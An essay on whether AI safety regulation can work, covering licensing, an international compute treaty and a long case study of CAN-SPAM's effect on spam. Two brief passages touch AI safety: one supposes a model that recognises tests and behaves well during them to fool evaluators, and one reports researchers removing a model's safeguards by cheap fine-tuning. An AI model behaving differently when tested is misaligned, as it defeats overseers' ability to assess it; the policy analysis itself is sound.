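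Regulatory capture is the bending of rules or regulators to serve the industry they govern. In another scene, the agency keeps refusing computing power to a small team that wants to study how models work, while Lockheed Martin and Palantir get approval for huge projects on forms practically written for them. In a later scene, a law requires a licence for any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. This makes the useful open-weight models illegal, so everyone has to buy from the largest companies, whose profits double. Ball similarly fears that licensing would help a small group control AI and live off the rents.

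Tegmark's lighter classes would spare small developers some of this, but the few largest developers would still have the most at stake in each rule and the most money to spend on influencing it.

A law may also slow careful developers more than careless ones, because careful ones obey it. Suppose a careful developer is six months ahead of a careless rival. If compliance delays the careful developer by nine months and the rival ignores the law, the rival finishes first. The post describes a hypothetical version between countries, in which the United States shuts its laboratories, researchers move to India and Australia, and within one to four years the same work continues in places less concerned with safety. The danger arises only if the delay is longer than the lead and the law can't be enforced against the rival.

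Finally, the state may want to win the race itself. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes a belief, spreading among policymakers since 2022, that removing safety oversight will bring security through AI dominance. He thinks this is a mistake and that national security calls for stronger rules. But a sceptic can accept his description and conclude that governments with this belief are poor guardians of safety. Tegmark answered that there are two races, one for useful tools and one for a superintelligence that nobody can control, and that no government has a reason to win the second. A government that confuses them would race with or without a safety law. The law makes matters worse only if it gives that government new powers, such as deciding who gets computing resources.

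### How to tell that a rule has backfired

The fictional scenes show how a law could raise risk, but not how often it would. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use a mathematical model to work out one way a law could raise risk. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose system and makes it safe to some degree. A specialist firm then adapts it for a particular use and can make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

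A simple case with invented numbers shows the effect. Let the revenue be twice the final level of safety and let the companies split it equally (in the full model they can bargain over the split). If the developer adds a and the specialist adds b, their profits are:

developer: (a + b) − a²

specialist: (a + b) − b²

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
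|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Final product must reach 0.8; only the specialist is responsible | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Developer must add 0.6; final product must reach 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

In the second row, the developer stops spending on safety because it knows the law will force the specialist to make up the difference. The product ends up less safe than it would be with no law. With these numbers, this happens only when the minimum is between 0.75 and 1.0. A lower minimum changes nothing, and a somewhat higher one raises safety. In the third row, rules on both companies make the product safer and both companies richer.

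Laufer and colleagues found that the weak rule backfired under a wide range of assumptions, but only when it applied to the specialists alone. Their result is therefore an argument against exempting developers, not against regulating AI. Their model also rests on the generous assumption that regulators can measure safety and punish every violation.

Researchers could look for several signs that an AI law was doing harm. One would be that developers that had done more than the law required cut back to the legal minimum after it passed, while similar companies outside the law did not. If the law displaced safety work, safety staff would find fewer serious faults, or more faults would reach the public, than expected from the earlier trend. Signs of regulatory capture would include requirements that cost new companies far more than established ones without improving safety, or an agency that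 never refuses a large applicant. If the law drove dangerous work abroad, the number of large training runs in countries with weaker precautions would rise faster than before.

These comparisons would not be very precise because there are so few frontier developers. A company just below SB 53's revenue threshold may also differ from one just above it in many ways besides its legal obligations. Researchers would learn more if companies had to report their safety spending and serious incidents before the main rules took effect. Ball's support for transparency suggests that at least some sceptics would accept such a requirement.

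## The case that regulation can work, from rules for developers to an international halt

The sceptics also want some regulation. Ball supports transparency rules, and Yampolskiy supports a permanent ban. People who think regulation can work are divided in a similar way. Some would impose a series of legal duties on the few companies that train the most capable models. Others expect those duties to fail against superintelligence and think only an international halt would be enough, enforced by military force as a last resort.

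Neither group has to accept spam as a precedent, because almost anyone with an internet connection can send spam but few people can build a frontier model. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, based partly on the 2,708 names credited on six leading models. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants the halt, but their estimate is just as useful to someone who only wants to license developers.

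### Rules for the technology

Much legal writing on AI deals with particular uses, such as who pays when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin argue that the law should also cover the technology itself, starting while a model is still in development. One reason is that training produces abilities the developers didn't plan, and a law about particular uses can't help much until someone knows what those uses are. ChatGPT's developers, for example, trained it as a language model, and people later found that it could play chess well.

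Arbel and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked a Meta model how to get hold of the 1918 influenza virus in order to release it. The model, which had cost an estimated $5 million to train, refused. The researchers then spent about $200 on further training that removed the safeguards, and the altered model gave step-by-step advice. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that the recipe isn't the hardest part of making a bioweapon. But if anyone can download a model, testing its safeguards reveals little about what people will be able to do with it a week later.

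Because nobody can know the costs and benefits of AI with certainty, they favour precaution, with oversight before harm occurs and lawsuits after it. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, are warier of restrictions because these can reduce legitimate use more than misuse. For example, OpenAI's image generator blocked their request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. They would restrict an ability only if the possible harm is high, other measures aren't enough, and the restriction can be targeted.

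Sometimes it is best to regulate the materials needed to cause harm instead of the AI. A newly designed toxin harms nobody until someone makes it, and the export controls connected to the Chemical Weapons Convention mostly restrict ingredients rather than knowledge.

### From registration to liability

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) called for safety standards for the most capable models, for their developers to register and report to the government, and for powers to enforce the standards, possibly through licences. Such proposals can be arranged as six steps that follow a model through its life.

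The first is registration. Before a large training run, the developer tells an agency where it will happen and how much compute it will use. Registering takes little effort and makes nothing safer by itself, but an agency can't inspect a run it doesn't know about. It also makes some violations easy to prove, because whether a run was registered is a yes-or-no question.

Next, the developer assesses the risks before training starts. Anderljung and Hazell want such assessments to inform decisions about release and, increasingly, about development. But nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do. The developer could still commit, as part of the assessment, to testing the model at set points during training and stopping if the tests produce certain results. This would partly answer Yampolskiy's example of a model that becomes superintelligent two months into a nine-month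 training run.

Outsiders then test the model before release. Some companies already invite red teams, people who deliberately try to make a system do harm, and a law could make this compulsory. A second set of tests helps only if it catches problems that the first misses. Suppose the company's tests, the outside tests and monitoring after release each miss half of all dangerous models. If the misses are independent, one dangerous model in eight gets past all three. But a model that recognises tests and behaves well during them might fool both sets of testers, and if both tend to miss the same models, the share that gets past all three would be closer to one in four.

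After release, developers report serious incidents, as California already requires. Reports matter because, as Anderljung and Hazell point out, testers can't foresee every misuse of a general-purpose model. An agency that receives reports from all developers can also warn the others when it learns of a fault in one company's model.

The agency may then need the power to order a model's withdrawal. This is practical while the developer runs the model on its own computers, since the developer can block users or switch the model off. It is close to useless for an open-weight model, because users can keep the copies they have downloaded. Arbel and colleagues note that Meta's Llama 2 is a file of about 140 gigabytes that takes a little over an hour to download. The agency would have to act before such a model is released.

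Finally, liability covers harm that gets past the other checks. It encourages developers to take precautions that no regulator thought of, although it can't make them pay more than they own. The duties should fall on developers as well as on the firms that adapt their models, because Laufer and colleagues found that weak rules for those firms alone can backfire.

How strict this sequence is depends on whether the agency can refuse permission to train or release a model. If it can, the sequence is a licensing system, but if it can only read the reports, the sequence is mostly a disclosure law with a power of recall.

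### Stopping most people

Byrd (2024) argues in *A+AI*, a survey of threats from AI and possible remedies, that licensing and moratoriums are unlikely to accomplish much, particularly since bad actors can ignore them. But his table, which he calls a work in progress, rates licensing as a "limited" protection against several threats, including disinformation. "Limited" means that a measure probably works on less serious or poorly funded offenders, but not on determined ones with plenty of resources.

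Deterrence is useful because it leaves the authorities fewer offenders to pursue. *Why a research ban?*, a page accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses this argument to defend a much harsher law. It estimates that if publishing better AI algorithms were a crime, about 99.9 percent of people and almost every company would refrain, leaving police and intelligence agencies to deal with the remaining 0.1 percent.

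The page gives no source for the figure. If it is right, five of the 5,000 researchers at top companies would carry on, as would 70 of the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences. If ten million people have basic technical knowledge of AI, which is within Scher and colleagues' range, 10,000 of them would carry on. An intelligence agency could watch 70 people closely, but probably not 10,000, so the argument works much better for offences that require rare skills than for spam, which requires almost none.

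The people who ignore a law may be the most committed or have a government behind them, but they would have to work without the funding, publications and colleagues that researchers now have. Licensing would also help, because if five known companies file their reports, investigators can spend their time looking for a sixth that doesn't.

### Why delay might not be enough

Yudkowsky, who has argued for years that superintelligence would kill everyone, thinks partial measures hardly help. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he writes that stopping one coal plant leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air, but shutting down 5 percent of AI research wouldn't save 5 percent of humanity, because everyone would still die, only slightly later.

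He thinks each participant is replaceable. If a government ruined one AI company, others would buy the chips it would have used. If a researcher died before making a discovery, somebody else would make a different one a few months later. A national ban would not be enough either, since a superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people anywhere. He concludes that a ban has to hold everywhere.

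The "only" in his title also rules out violence by individuals. Yudkowsky says that attacking a company or a researcher would be wrong and wouldn't work, for the reasons just given. He accepts that law also rests on force, but people can avoid that force by learning what the law forbids and obeying it. So he wants governments to say plainly what they would do to a country that broke the ban. In the 2023 article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he wrote that they should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He means a conventional strike by states after diplomacy has failed.

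The argument depends on the premise that building superintelligence would almost certainly be fatal. If the danger depends on how careful the developer is, rules that make developers more careful save lives on average, and the comparison with coal isn't so bad. Yudkowsky also gives little weight to what people could do with a delay. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt that could last decades, say that even a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. Five years might be long enough to negotiate the treaty Yudkowsky wants.

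### The terms of a halt

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium that borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The more recent MIRI draft would start with the United States and China as the first members of an executive council, and other countries would then join. Only members could own large groups of AI chips, so countries would have to join to use advanced AI on their own territory.

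The draft divides training by the amount of compute:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No permission needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run, which may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. It would have been illegal to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that used about 3 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models, but they couldn't retrain them with more than 10^23 operations. The middle band is in effect a very strict licensing system, so the halt also depends on licensing being effective.

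The draft also bans research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on narrow applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

Inspection relies heavily on tracking chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to put any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a declared facility, where inspectors would continuously check what the chips were doing. To catch secret work, governments would use intelligence agencies, interviews with researchers, and asylum for whistleblowers. They could also request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and the host would have to give access within 24 hours of the council's decision.

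The draft treaty's first responses to violations are talks, sanctions and visa bans. If those fail, a member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the facility. It would have to explain its action publicly and stop once the threat was gone, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

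A challenge inspection requires the consensus of the council, so China and the United States could each veto an inspection on their own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each run its own verification, and by allowing any member with credible evidence of a violation to act. But the two countries best able to build superintelligence would then restrain each other mainly through spying and the threat of force, while the council could put far more pressure on smaller countries.

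### When training gets cheap

The halt depends on training being expensive. *Why a research ban?* says that if powerful AI can one day be trained on widely available consumer hardware, the measures "would need to become onerous, and would fail more quickly". It therefore argues for banning research into better algorithms as well as large training runs.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, it falls by a factor of 100 in a little over four years. A training run of 10^22 operations, which needs no permission, could then produce a model as capable as a forbidden run of 10^24 produces today. The smaller run would take about a week on 16 H100s, the largest group of chips that the draft leaves unmonitored.

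The council could lower the limits, but it would soon have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong anyway. A research ban that worked fairly well would give the council much more time. If it cut the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.3-fold (an invented figure), the same hundredfold fall would take between 17 and 18 years. Progress isn't that steady, though. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another discovery like that could suddenly weaken the treaty.

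### Too weak or out of reach

Supporters of a halt think rules for developers are too weak to prevent a single final catastrophe. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows how to make a superintelligence share human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". On this view, a company could pass every test and still build something that kills everyone.

A regulator with the power to refuse can reject any model that the developer hasn't shown to be safe, but it might give in if companies and politicians pressed it to approve a valuable product. The rules would also deal with smaller disasters, such as an attack that uses a stolen model, which are worth preventing in any case.

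Rules for developers could also make an international halt easier to reach. MIRI's staged plan starts with declarations, information sharing and work on verification, then moves to advance notice of large training runs, and only later to limits. A country that already had a register of developers and trained inspectors would be better prepared for each stage, but it might stay at the first one for too long. Scher and colleagues warn that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train new models, which requires more invasive monitoring.

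The main objection to the halt is that no government will agree to it. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough, but they expect leaders who come to understand the danger to act. They may be right, but this is a prediction about people who haven't been persuaded yet. A better reply is that a halt could attract supporters who don't fear extinction, because it would also slow mass unemployment and the development of new weapons. Yudkowsky offers some slight evidence that politicians listen. He told the backers of a proposed national ban on new data centres that a foreign data centre would be just as dangerous, and the backers later added limits on exporting chips.

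Critics also fear that so much monitoring would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues admit that it could, but they think the present course is worse, because a private company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. They compare the treaty with building superintelligence under little public oversight. Rules for developers would be a third option, with less monitoring than the treaty and more oversight than there is now.

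An incomplete halt would gain some time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

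## Anti-spam laws and what they changed

Anti-spam laws are among the easiest to test of the laws Yampolskiy mentioned, partly because the main American one took effect on a known date, January 1, 2004.

### From one advertisement to 36 state laws

In 1994, the lawyers Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel posted an advertisement headed "Green Card Lottery – Final One?" to more than 5,500 boards on Usenet, a network of public discussion groups. *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet*, a 2026 essay by Coyne in *Issues in Science and Technology*, calls this the internet's first major spam event. Until then, internet users had punished nuisances with abuse, pranks and counter-hacking. Canter and Siegel responded with a book arguing that internet users' customs had no legal standing and that businesses were free to ignore them.

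Congress had a precedent for a strict law in its 1991 ban on unsolicited advertising by fax. The courts upheld that ban, partly because junk faxes shift the advertiser's costs onto the recipient. Spam does this too. But the Direct Marketing Association warned that heavy regulation could "strangle electronic commerce at birth", and even the fairly mild federal bills of 2001 failed.

By 2003, according to Coyne, 36 states had passed their own anti-spam laws. Twenty-two required a label such as "ADV" in the subject line, so that people could easily filter out advertisements. Twenty-six let recipients sue. California and Delaware had the strictest laws, opt-in rules that prohibited commercial email unless the recipient had agreed to it beforehand.

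In December 2003, the U.S. Congress replaced most state spam laws with one federal law, the *CAN-SPAM Act of 2003*. In the act's findings, Congress estimated that spam made up over half of all email, up from 7 percent in 2001. It also said that the state laws did not appear to have worked, partly because an email address doesn't show where its owner lives, so law-abiding businesses couldn't tell which state's rules applied. But it found that most spam was fraudulent or deceptive, and uncertainty about which law applied was probably not a problem for the people sending it.

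### What the law required and who could enforce it

CAN-SPAM allows anyone to send unsolicited email advertisements that meet certain conditions. The header, which records where a message came from, must not be materially false, and the subject line must not mislead. The message must identify itself as an advertisement and give the sender's postal address. It must also include a way to opt out of further messages that works for at least 30 days, and the sender must stop within ten business days of a refusal. Because the rule is opt-out, people may have to refuse separately each company that has their address.

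The Act also created crimes, such as hacking into other people's computers to send spam through them, punishable by up to five years in prison in the worst cases. The Justice Department could prosecute these, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), some other federal agencies, state authorities and internet providers could bring civil cases. Ordinary recipients could not sue under the Act.

The law allowed large penalties. An internet provider could claim up to $100 for every message with a false header, and a court could triple the total if the violation was deliberate. Someone who deliberately sent 100,000 such messages could therefore owe up to $30 million. For violations that didn't involve false headers, Congress capped a provider's damages at $1 million before any tripling.

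The preemption clause overrode any state law that specifically regulated commercial email, except to the extent that it prohibited falsity or deception. This exception has had some effect. The law firm Orrick (2009) described a case in which the court let a California claim over forged headers and misleading subject lines survive, although the defendants argued that the Act blocked it. But the states' labeling and consent requirements no longer applied. FindLaw's *Congressional Cure-All For Consumers’ Clogged Inboxes* names preemption as the main reason industry supported the Act, and notes that California's new law was due to take effect on January 1, 2004, the same day as CAN-SPAM.

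### Who obeyed

The most frequent measurements came from MX Logic, a company that filtered email for about 900 corporate customers. Each week it took a random sample of 10,000 messages and checked whether they met some of the law's requirements. InternetNews' *CAN-SPAM in Effect?* (2005) reports that compliance ranged from 0.54 percent in July 2004 to 7 percent in December. Over the year, about 97 percent of the messages broke the law. The improvement didn't last. Davis's *Can Spam Compliance Down In August* (2005) reports compliance of 4 percent for the first seven months of 2005 and 3 percent for August.

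MX Logic sold spam filters, so it had an interest in showing that the law wasn't enough. A bigger problem is that the company drew its samples from email its filters had already classified as spam, according to Route Fifty's *Spammers continue to ignore Can-Spam law* (2004). A newsletter from a respectable shop would usually have been left out. The checks may also have changed. Early in 2004 MX Logic looked for a postal address and a way to opt out, but Davis's description of the 2005 checks mentions the subject line and not the address.

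A smaller study that did not rely on a filter company reached a similar result. *CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl, 2009) summarises the study, in which Grimes collected advertisements from email accounts and judged whether each one complied with the law. About 14 percent complied six months after the law took effect, and just under 6 percent did after two years. Grimes used five accounts the first time and only two the second, so the fall may partly reflect which spammers had those addresses. Even so, there is little sign that compliance was improving.

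Federal Trade Commission staff signed up for promotional email from 100 leading online retailers and later asked them to stop. They found that every retailer that sent email offered a way to opt out, and that 89 percent honoured all three opt-out requests.

| Study | Messages examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MX Logic, July 2004 | Email that its filters had caught | 0.54% complied |
| MX Logic, December 2004 | Email that its filters had caught | 7% complied |
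| Grimes, 2004 | Advertisements sent to five accounts | 14.3% complied |
| Grimes, 2006 | Advertisements sent to two of those accounts | 5.7% complied |
| FTC, 2005 | Email from leading online retailers | 89% of retailers honoured opt-outs |

These results are consistent. The retailers had brands to protect and addresses where a court could reach them, and opting people out cost them little. Most spammers had none of those reasons to comply. The retailers are the better comparison for frontier developers, although a duty to remove someone from a mailing list is a very weak test of whether a company would obey a rule that cost it billions. The FTC also didn't measure how many of the retailers had honoured opt-out requests before 2004, so we can't tell how much of their compliance was due to the law.

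### Less spam, or different spam?

In *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (December 2005), the Federal Trade Commission told Congress that the Act was effective. Legitimate marketers were following it, and the authorities and internet providers had brought more than 50 cases. Spam volume had begun to level off, and less of it was reaching inboxes, which the FTC attributed to better filters. An FTC press release also claimed that "rigorous law enforcement" had deterred spammers.

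The agency was assessing its own enforcement, and counts of cases are the kind of evidence Stigler distrusted. But that same month, *The Web* (2005), a United Press International column, quoted the lawyer Edward Naughton, who called the Act "largely ineffective" and said most data showed spam increasing.

Both sides could find numbers to support them. The security company MessageLabs found that spam rose from 60 percent of email to 80 percent in the first year of the Act. But Pew Research Center cites figures from the same company showing a fall from 94 percent in July 2004 to 74 percent in November, with dips that seemed to follow publicised lawsuits. Whether the law appears to have worked therefore depends on whether one starts counting in January or July. It also depends on whether one counts spam messages or their share of all email. The FTC's count of spam received per day was levelling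 off while MessageLabs found that spam's share of all email was rising.

The FTC also found that spam increasingly carried malicious software or tried to trick people into revealing passwords and bank details (phishing). An industry group counted 176 separate phishing attacks in January 2004 and 14,135 in July 2005, an eightyfold increase. CAN-SPAM doesn't cover purely malicious emails because they aren't advertisements. The FTC didn't ask Congress to extend the Act, since other laws already prohibited this kind of fraud.

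Probably little of this shift from advertising to phishing came from spammers trying to avoid the Act, because stealing bank details is a more serious crime than selling dubious pills. Phishing may have paid better. The shift makes the volume figures less useful as a measure of harm, because a thousand phishing emails can do much more damage than a thousand advertisements.

### Two studies by the same researcher

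Alex Kigerl, a criminologist, tried to replace these competing figures with a statistical test. For his 2009 study, he used 2,071,965 spam messages received between February 1998 and December 2008 at bait addresses, which exist only to attract spam. He counted the messages in each month and tested whether the series shifted from its earlier trend in January 2004, when the Act took effect. This design is called an interrupted time series.

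He found that the Act had no observable effect on the amount of spam and made no clear difference to the share of messages that included a postal address or mentioned unsubscribing. Subject lines appeared to become less accurate, but that decline began in 2002, and the accuracy ratings, made by software, often differed from a human reader's.

Kigerl's finding of "no observable effect" does not rule out a large effect. His estimate, converted from logarithms, is a fall in spam of about 12 percent, but the 95 percent margin of error runs from a fall of about 55 percent to a rise of about 69 percent. Spam varied so much from month to month that the law could have halved it and the test could still have missed the change. His model also looked for a sudden shift in January 2004, so it could easily miss an effect that grew as the authorities began to win cases.

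Spam was growing along with the internet, and Kigerl thought the law might have come too early in that growth for a clean comparison. He also tried to test whether spammers had moved abroad, and called the result inconclusive. The share of spam sent from American computers didn't change, but spammers often send messages through other people's hijacked machines, so a computer's location is weak evidence of the spammer's.

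Kigerl's later study, *Evaluation of the CAN SPAM Act* (2014), used 5,490,905 messages from March 1998 to November 2013. He measured how actively the authorities enforced the law each month, rather than just whether the law was in force. A rarely enforced law might have no effect on average, even if each prosecution does some good.

*Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl, 2015) reports that months with more trials and convictions were followed by months with less spam. More total days in custody were also associated with less spam, but fines made no difference. More news articles about spammers being detained, however, were associated with more spam. Kigerl suggests that these articles emboldened other spammers because many of the detentions were so short that the punishment looked trivial.

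Kigerl explains the result for fines by saying that many spammers earn enough to pay them. Another possible explanation is that the expected penalty is small, partly because some offenders pay very little of what they owe. In one FTC case, the defendants agreed to a judgment of $230,000, and the agency suspended all but $20,000 because they couldn't pay the rest. Kigerl's first study also cites an estimate that only 5 percent of cybercriminals are caught. If a spammer faced a 5 percent chance of a $20,000 penalty, the expected penalty would be $1,000. By Becker's inequality, spamming would pay for anyone who expected to earn more than that.

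The later study is more informative than the earlier one, but it doesn't prove that prosecutions reduced spam. If the authorities tend to bring cases when spam is unusually high, spam may fall the next month anyway. Improvements in filtering or the closure of a large spam operation could also coincide with a run of trials. Kigerl controlled for various economic and technological trends, which helps, but he could only control for what he could measure. He also counted enforcement from news reports, so his data omit cases that no journalist covered.

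The number of comparisons is another reason for caution. The dissertation tested 17 measures of spammers' behaviour against 11 measures of enforcement and public attention, which makes 187 pairs. If none of the pairs were connected, about nine would still pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance. The results for trials and custody may be real, but they need confirmation from other data.

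If custody did reduce spam, it may have worked through incapacitation rather than deterrence, since a spammer in jail can't easily send spam. If a few people were responsible for a large share of it, locking them up would reduce the total without frightening anybody else. The distinction affects policy because deterrence can work on thousands of offenders at once, while incapacitation works only on those the police catch.

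### Would requiring consent have worked better?

Unlike US law, Australia's Spam Act of 2003 and Canada's anti-spam law, which came into force in 2014, generally require a sender to have the recipient's consent before sending a commercial message. This makes violations easier to prove, because the burden is on the sender to show that the recipient agreed to receive the message. If the sender can't, an investigator doesn't have to show that a subject line was misleading.

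In 2009 Kigerl thought that banning all unsolicited email would probably have changed little, because most spam was already illegal for other reasons. But by 2015 he favoured an opt-in rule, mainly because legitimate marketers would obey it and send fewer annoying advertisements.

About 3 percent of the spam in MX Logic's 2004 samples complied with CAN-SPAM. If a consent rule had stopped every sender willing to follow the law and no others, the amount of spam in the filters would have fallen by roughly 3 percent. The effect on ordinary inboxes could have been much larger, since most unwanted lawful advertising was never in those samples. A consent rule could therefore succeed against unwanted marketing while doing almost nothing about fraud.

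The total amount of spam that Canadians or Australians receive is a poor measure of how well their anti-spam laws work, because much of it comes from countries where those laws don't apply. A further fall in Canada after its law took effect in 2014 could also have continued an earlier trend, since the FTC cited studies in 2005 that showed less spam reaching people there. A better test would compare messages from Canadian senders with messages from similar senders elsewhere, before and after the law, and would count marketing separately from fraud.

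National laws can also help people in other countries. In 2004 the FTC sued a group in Australia that was sending Americans spam with unsupported claims about health and diet products. An Australian agency gave the FTC information and helped it deliver the legal papers.

### A weak law or an invisible offender?

Coyne argues that much of CAN-SPAM's failure came from choices Congress made. Congress chose an opt-out rule, gave recipients no right to sue and overrode stricter state laws. It told the FTC to enforce the law but gave it no extra money or staff. It also limited the law to commercial email, although Representative Ed Markey had argued for a broader law that would anticipate spam on mobile phones. In Coyne's view, people then concluded from the failure of a weak law that nobody could govern the internet.

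The alternative explanation is that no law could have done much, because investigators couldn't find the spammers. The email system of the time didn't verify senders' addresses. The FTC reported estimates that 48 to 75 percent of spam came from hijacked computers. Spammers also registered websites under false names and kept their money abroad. The agency couldn't force foreign companies to reveal who had registered a website. It also couldn't require companies to keep its inquiries secret, so a suspect might learn of the investigation and disappear.

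The compliance figures count against part of Coyne's argument. About 97 percent of the spam in MX Logic's samples broke even the weak rules Congress had passed. A sender who won't include a working unsubscribe link is unlikely to ask for consent, so stricter rules alone would have made little difference to most spam. More lawsuits might not have helped much either, because a recipient has even less chance than the FTC of tracing a message through a hijacked computer.

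Coyne's argument about enforcement is stronger. Tracing a spammer was difficult, but often possible with enough time and money. Even when the FTC couldn't identify the sender, it could pursue the seller whose products the spam advertised, and a seller has to collect payment somehow. In one FTC case, the defendant sent his proceeds to Latvia and gave a Swedish contact address. In another, the defendants operated through a company registered in Cyprus. In both cases, the people behind the spam turned out to be in the United States. A better-funded agency could presumably have brought more such cases, and if Kigerl's later results are right, more trials and convictions would have reduced spam.

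Coyne concedes that spam was hard to trace and doesn't claim that the states would have found a perfect solution. The two explanations also overlap, since spammers are even harder to find when the agency looking for them has no extra staff. But if spam law failed mainly because spammers were anonymous, its failure is weak evidence about how regulation would work on companies with known headquarters. It is more relevant to them if the law failed because Congress gave in to industry and didn't pay for enforcement, which could happen with any industry, however easy its members are to find.

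Coyne sees a parallel in current efforts to override state AI laws. One risk is losing evidence about how those laws would work. Congress replaced California's consent rule with a federal one on the day California's was due to begin, which removed the best chance of comparing the two.

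## Filters, shutdowns and bank pressure against spam

Most spammers ignored CAN-SPAM, yet people kept using email. Spam stayed tolerable mainly because email providers, network companies and card networks acted against it, and the law helped some of them do so.

### One sale in 12.5 million messages

A spam campaign makes money if

chance of a sale × profit per sale > cost of sending one message.

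Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated a working spam operation for *Spamalytics* (2008) to measure the chance that spam leads to a sale. The Storm botnet, a network of hijacked computers, was sending advertisements for an online pharmacy. The researchers ran eight machines that relayed orders from Storm's operators to the computers that sent the spam. They altered the orders so that the links in the spam led to a harmless copy of the pharmacy, and counted a sale whenever a visitor reached the purchase page.

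In 26 days, almost 350 million spam messages produced 28 sales, or about one for every 12.5 million. Paper mail advertising gets a response from about 2 percent of recipients, but each letter costs at least 25 cents.

The 28 orders would have brought in $2,731.88. The researchers had handled only about 1.5 percent of Storm's network, so they estimated that the whole campaign earned about $7,000 a day. It would have earned roughly $3.5 million in a year at a similar rate.

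Sending spam does cost something, though. Senders for hire reportedly charged just under $80 per million messages, so 350 million would have cost more than $25,000, about ten times the revenue. The advertiser also had to share that revenue with the pharmacy. Kanich and colleagues calculated that hiring a sender would make sense only at a twentieth of the price, and suspected that Storm's operators were advertising the drugs themselves. If so, their profit margin may have been thin, and a fairly small rise in costs might have stopped them. These figures come from one campaign by one botnet, and Kanich and colleagues warn against applying its sales rate to others.

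Spam costs society far more than it earns spammers. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley 2012) estimates that it cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. The ratio is about 100 to 1, and would be higher if it included costs outside the United States. A working version of the article (Reiley and Rao 2012) puts the ratio at three times that of car theft. On these figures, a government could spend many times spammers' earnings to stop them and still leave society better off.

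### Filters

In 2005 the Federal Trade Commission tested how well email filters blocked spam. Its staff opened 150 email accounts, 50 at a provider with no filter and 50 at each of two providers with filters, and posted the addresses on 50 internet sites. After five weeks, the unfiltered accounts had received 8,885 spam messages. The filtered accounts had received 1,208 and 422, so the filters had apparently blocked 86.4 and 95.2 percent.

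The calculation assumes that spammers sent about the same amount to all three providers. The results also varied over time. O'Reilly's *FTC fudges spam filter study* (2005), which describes the test as offering little new insight, reports that the weaker filter had blocked only 78 percent after two weeks. Because nobody used these accounts for real correspondence, the test couldn't measure how often the filters would block mail that people wanted.

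Even so, 86 percent is far larger than Kigerl's very uncertain estimate of 12 percent for CAN-SPAM. eWeek's *FTC Touts Anti-Spam Technologies* reports that the FTC concluded such technologies "may be dramatically reducing the burden of spam on consumers".

Filters also change how spammers behave. If a filter stops 95 percent of a spammer's messages, he has to send 20 times as many to reach the same number of inboxes. Kanich and colleagues write that filtering pushed spammers to send more messages and vary the wording of each. Filters can therefore reduce the spam people see while increasing the amount sent, so counts of spam sent are a poor guide to how much reaches inboxes.

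Providers also refuse mail from computers that have recently sent spam. Of 40,864 Storm computers that reported back on their deliveries, 81 percent appeared on a widely used blocklist. Most were on it before the researchers saw them receive any orders, and half of those added later were listed within an hour and a half. Deliveries to most domains succeeded less often once a computer was listed, but some providers seemed to use no effective defence.

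According to Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012), providers were by then stopping the overwhelming majority of spam before it reached a junk folder. The law helped mainly by leaving them free to do this. A 1996 federal statute protects American providers from liability for blocking objectionable material in good faith, and CAN-SPAM didn't require them to deliver mail that complied with the act.

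### Private rules for bulk senders

Filtering costs large providers less per user, and Reiley and Rao argue that this helped concentrate email in a few companies. That concentration then let those companies set rules for senders.

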